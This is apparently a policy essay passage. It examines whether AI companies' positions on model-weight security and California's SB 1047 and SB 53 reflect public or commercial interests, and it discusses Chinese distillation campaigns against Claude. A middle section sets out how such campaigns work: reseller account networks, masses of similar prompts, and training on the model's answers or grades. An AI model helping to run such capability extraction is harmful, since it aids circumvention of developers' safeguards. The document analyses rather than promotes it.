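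The last suspicion is that companies argue for stronger security to repair their reputations. The Associated Press linked Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's disbanding of its safety team a month earlier. A company trying to look responsible would probably favor visible gestures and avoid public quarrels with people who worry about safety.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. By the estimates RAND cites, Google's Gemini Ultra would have passed the cost threshold, but GPT-4 would not have.

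Before training such a model, a developer would have needed "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, appropriate to the model's risks. The protections had to take account of "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers, including many state hacking groups, who work their way into an organisation and stay there. The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic applied nine months later leaves out state programmes that specifically target the company, so the bill might have required more of Anthropic than its own policy did, depending largely on what a court considered reasonable.

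Three other provisions bear on theft. The bill would have required developers to:

- hire an independent auditor every year, from 2026, to check that they were complying
- show the state attorney general their full safety plan and audit report on request, even if they removed trade secrets from the published plan
- report a theft of model weights to the attorney general if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe

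SB 53, the law California passed a year later, has a weaker reporting rule.

### What the four companies wrote about it

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes, which did not include removing the security duty. But it wanted the state to enforce only four duties before a catastrophe happened: publishing a safety plan, following it, describing it honestly, and not creating an imminent catastrophic danger. Each company would decide what its plan contained. If a developer promised only weak security and kept that promise, the state could have done little until someone stole the model and used it to cause a catastrophe.

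Anthropic's reason was that AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions work. This is a good argument about tests for dangerous abilities, which researchers were still inventing, but a much less convincing one about lab security. Anthropic itself had proposed applying existing software standards to AI a year earlier, and RAND had published its detailed benchmarks two months before the letter.

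Anthropic made two smaller requests that would also have affected security. It wanted 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, because a short deadline might distract the people dealing with it. It also wanted narrower protection for whistleblowers, in case "spurious" complaints leaked its intellectual property. An employee who reported that too many colleagues could copy the weights might still have been protected, but only if the complaint concerned a false statement or a breach of the company's own plan.

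Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, the amended bill let the attorney general seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger. Bruna de Castro e Silva of the AI governance company Saidot complained that the amendments advanced corporate interests.

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). The company still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous, and that the attorney general could ask a court to intervene before any harm had happened. That power to intervene early may be the bill's most valuable one against theft, because a court order cannot retrieve weights that a thief has already copied.

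OpenAI (2024) sent its own letter the same day, opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that dangers such as biological weapons are matters of national security, which federal agencies understand better than state officials. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon objected to state officials enforcing safety plans. He raised no objection to guarding models against theft.

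Kwon's point about expertise is strong when applied to theft, since intelligence agencies know far more about foreign hackers than California does. But he named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, and none would have required developers to secure their models. As he described them, they would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened the AI workforce. Seven months later, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws of this kind and proposed a voluntary partnership.

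Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for safety testing. He also objected that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

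Neither article reports an objection to guarding unreleased weights. The security duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it would not have stopped Meta from publishing a model. Meta was more worried about liability, and argued that developers would publish less if they could be held responsible for everything strangers did with their models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all have a stake in open software, supported the bill's aims but feared that it would harm the open-source community.

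In his September *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to regulate models by their training cost or their actual risks.

### Which explanations fit

Most of the evidence is against the theory that large developers wanted to burden small ones. The bill's $100 million threshold exempted nearly all start-ups, and three of the four large companies opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for a way to raise the threshold over time. However, more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against the bill, and many start-ups feared losing the open models they build their products on.

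The theory that the companies wanted to hurt open competitors fits the evidence slightly better. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so it would have lost little if Meta had stopped publishing Llama's. But OpenAI's and Google's best models were also closed, and if hurting open competitors had been their main aim, we would expect them to have favored the bill.

Reputation doesn't explain OpenAI's conduct very well either. The company opposed a well-known safety bill three months after losing its best-known safety researchers, when a company mainly worried about its image might have kept quiet. According to The Markup, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo backed the bill and told the news outlet CalMatters that he didn't think OpenAI should be trusted to follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake.

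OpenAI, Google and Meta behaved roughly as the commercial explanation predicts. They had voluntarily promised the White House that they would protect their model weights, then opposed a bill that would have made a similar promise enforceable. They may have supported the security duty but thought the rest of the bill would do more harm than good. However, OpenAI did not offer in its letter to support a narrower state bill that kept that duty.

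Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It said that a proposed binding law would probably do more good than harm, while its largest competitors were trying to stop it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. A company with purely commercial motives could have stayed silent both times.

But neither law would have burdened Anthropic much. In its July letter, Anthropic called safety plans a "reasonable burden" and noted that it already had one. When it later asked for government testing, it had already accepted such testing voluntarily for one of its models, as Jones (2025) noted in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. SB 53 is also "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, it largely lets companies choose what goes into their plans.

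Rules like these can help a careful company commercially. If Anthropic already pays for strong security, a law that makes its competitors pay too removes their cost advantage. Wiener's office described SB 53 as creating a "level playing field". This benefit makes Anthropic's support weaker evidence that it is making a sacrifice, but it isn't a reason to dismiss that support, because the public gains as well.

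### The complaints about distillation

Distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, offers a different way to tell the motives apart. Guarding the weights does not prevent it, so a developer that worried only about stolen weights would have little to say about it.

The developers have had a great deal to say. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

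| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

Anthropic described how such a campaign works. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the copier buys access from a reseller that runs a large network of accounts and replaces each one that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers. The copier then sends many thousands of similar prompts about one skill. It can train its own model on Claude's answers, or have Claude grade that model's attempts and train it on the scores. When Anthropic released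 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In September 2026 three federal agencies largely backed the companies' account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic had accused, and said they had been copying American models since at least late 2024. It lists customer interfaces, cloud services and resellers as the routes. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

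Anthropic put national security first in its explanation. It argued that copied models probably lack the original's safeguards, so a government or a terrorist could use them freely, and that the danger multiplies if the copier publishes the weights. It had some evidence on safeguards. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it said that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was clear. But it also said that R1 did not show abilities that directly threatened national security, which makes those answers less worrying.

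The commercial harm is easier to see. Anthropic said that the copiers went after Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which are the reasons customers choose it over a rival. The targets it listed did not include biology or weapons. Unnamed US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to Hindustan Times. The two kinds of harm overlap, because coding skill can help hackers.

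There is also a technical reason to think distillation is less dangerous than weight theft, though not necessarily less expensive for the developer. A copier can learn only from the answers it gets, so if Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the copier doesn't get the explanation. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities and can train away the refusals. A developer worried mainly about catastrophic misuse should therefore complain more about weak weight security than about distillation, but in 2026 the companies' public complaints were mostly about distillation.

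They may have had practical reasons for this. A company can publish details of a distillation campaign without revealing much about its defences. These campaigns were also happening, whereas nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model. Still, commercial self-interest is the simplest explanation for how quickly competitors cooperated. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

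Companies also used these complaints to support policies they already wanted. Anthropic, which had wanted export controls for years, wrote that the copying reinforced "the rationale for export controls". It argued that copying at scale takes advanced chips, and that people unaware of the copying would see rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed. It said that this progress depended "in significant part" on American models but did not estimate how much. Newton had noticed something similar in 2025, when OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek's success to argue for policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known.

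Some critics found the complaints hypocritical. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that many people accuse the same American companies of training their models on other people's work without permission. The accusation affects how much sympathy the companies deserve as owners, but not whether a copied model is dangerous.

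### Where the owner's interest and the public's part

Developers and the public have mostly the same interest in preventing theft. When a model is stolen, its owner loses customers and the thief gets a version without safeguards, so the first few measures against theft benefit both, even if the developer acts only out of self-interest. But their interests differ in at least three ways.

The first is secrecy, which developers have good reason to use to protect their defences from thieves, but which also hides their failures from customers, investors and regulators. Under the compromise in SB 1047, auditors and the attorney general would have seen the full documents, while the public would have seen a redacted safety plan. Anthropic acknowledged that the public could not verify whether companies followed their plans and called for more transparency, but it still had concerns about parts of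 the bill, including the audits.

The harm from a stolen model also falls largely on people who had no say in how the developer guarded it. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told VentureBeat that a flaw in ordinary open-source software mostly harms the people who installed it, while an open model can harm people whom someone deliberately targets with it. A stolen model can be used against people in the same way.

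A model's owner therefore has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost the owner $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion, and that a security programme costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 12 per cent to 2 per cent. The programme would save the owner an average of $100 million a year, so paying for it would lose the owner money. It would save everyone else an average of $500 million a year, so the public would want it. This gap between the owner's interest and the public's exists whenever outsiders bear part of the loss, and it grows as models become more dangerous.

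Making developers pay for the harm would narrow the gap. In July 2024 Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition called the bill's liability risks "untenable". Liability also has limits, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its worth, and investigators might never trace an attack to a stolen model.

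The interests of the developer and the public diverge again as a model ages. The model loses commercial value once better ones are on sale, but it remains just as capable of helping someone make a weapon. The earlier version of SB 1047 allowed deletion of a model's weights as a legal remedy. Anthropic asked legislators to replace this with "full securing", under which the developer would delete most copies and keep a minimal number under strong protection. It argued that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create. Keeping a well-guarded copy is better for the owner than keeping none, but whether it is better for the public depends on how dangerous the model is and whether the developer keeps protecting it after it stops earning money.
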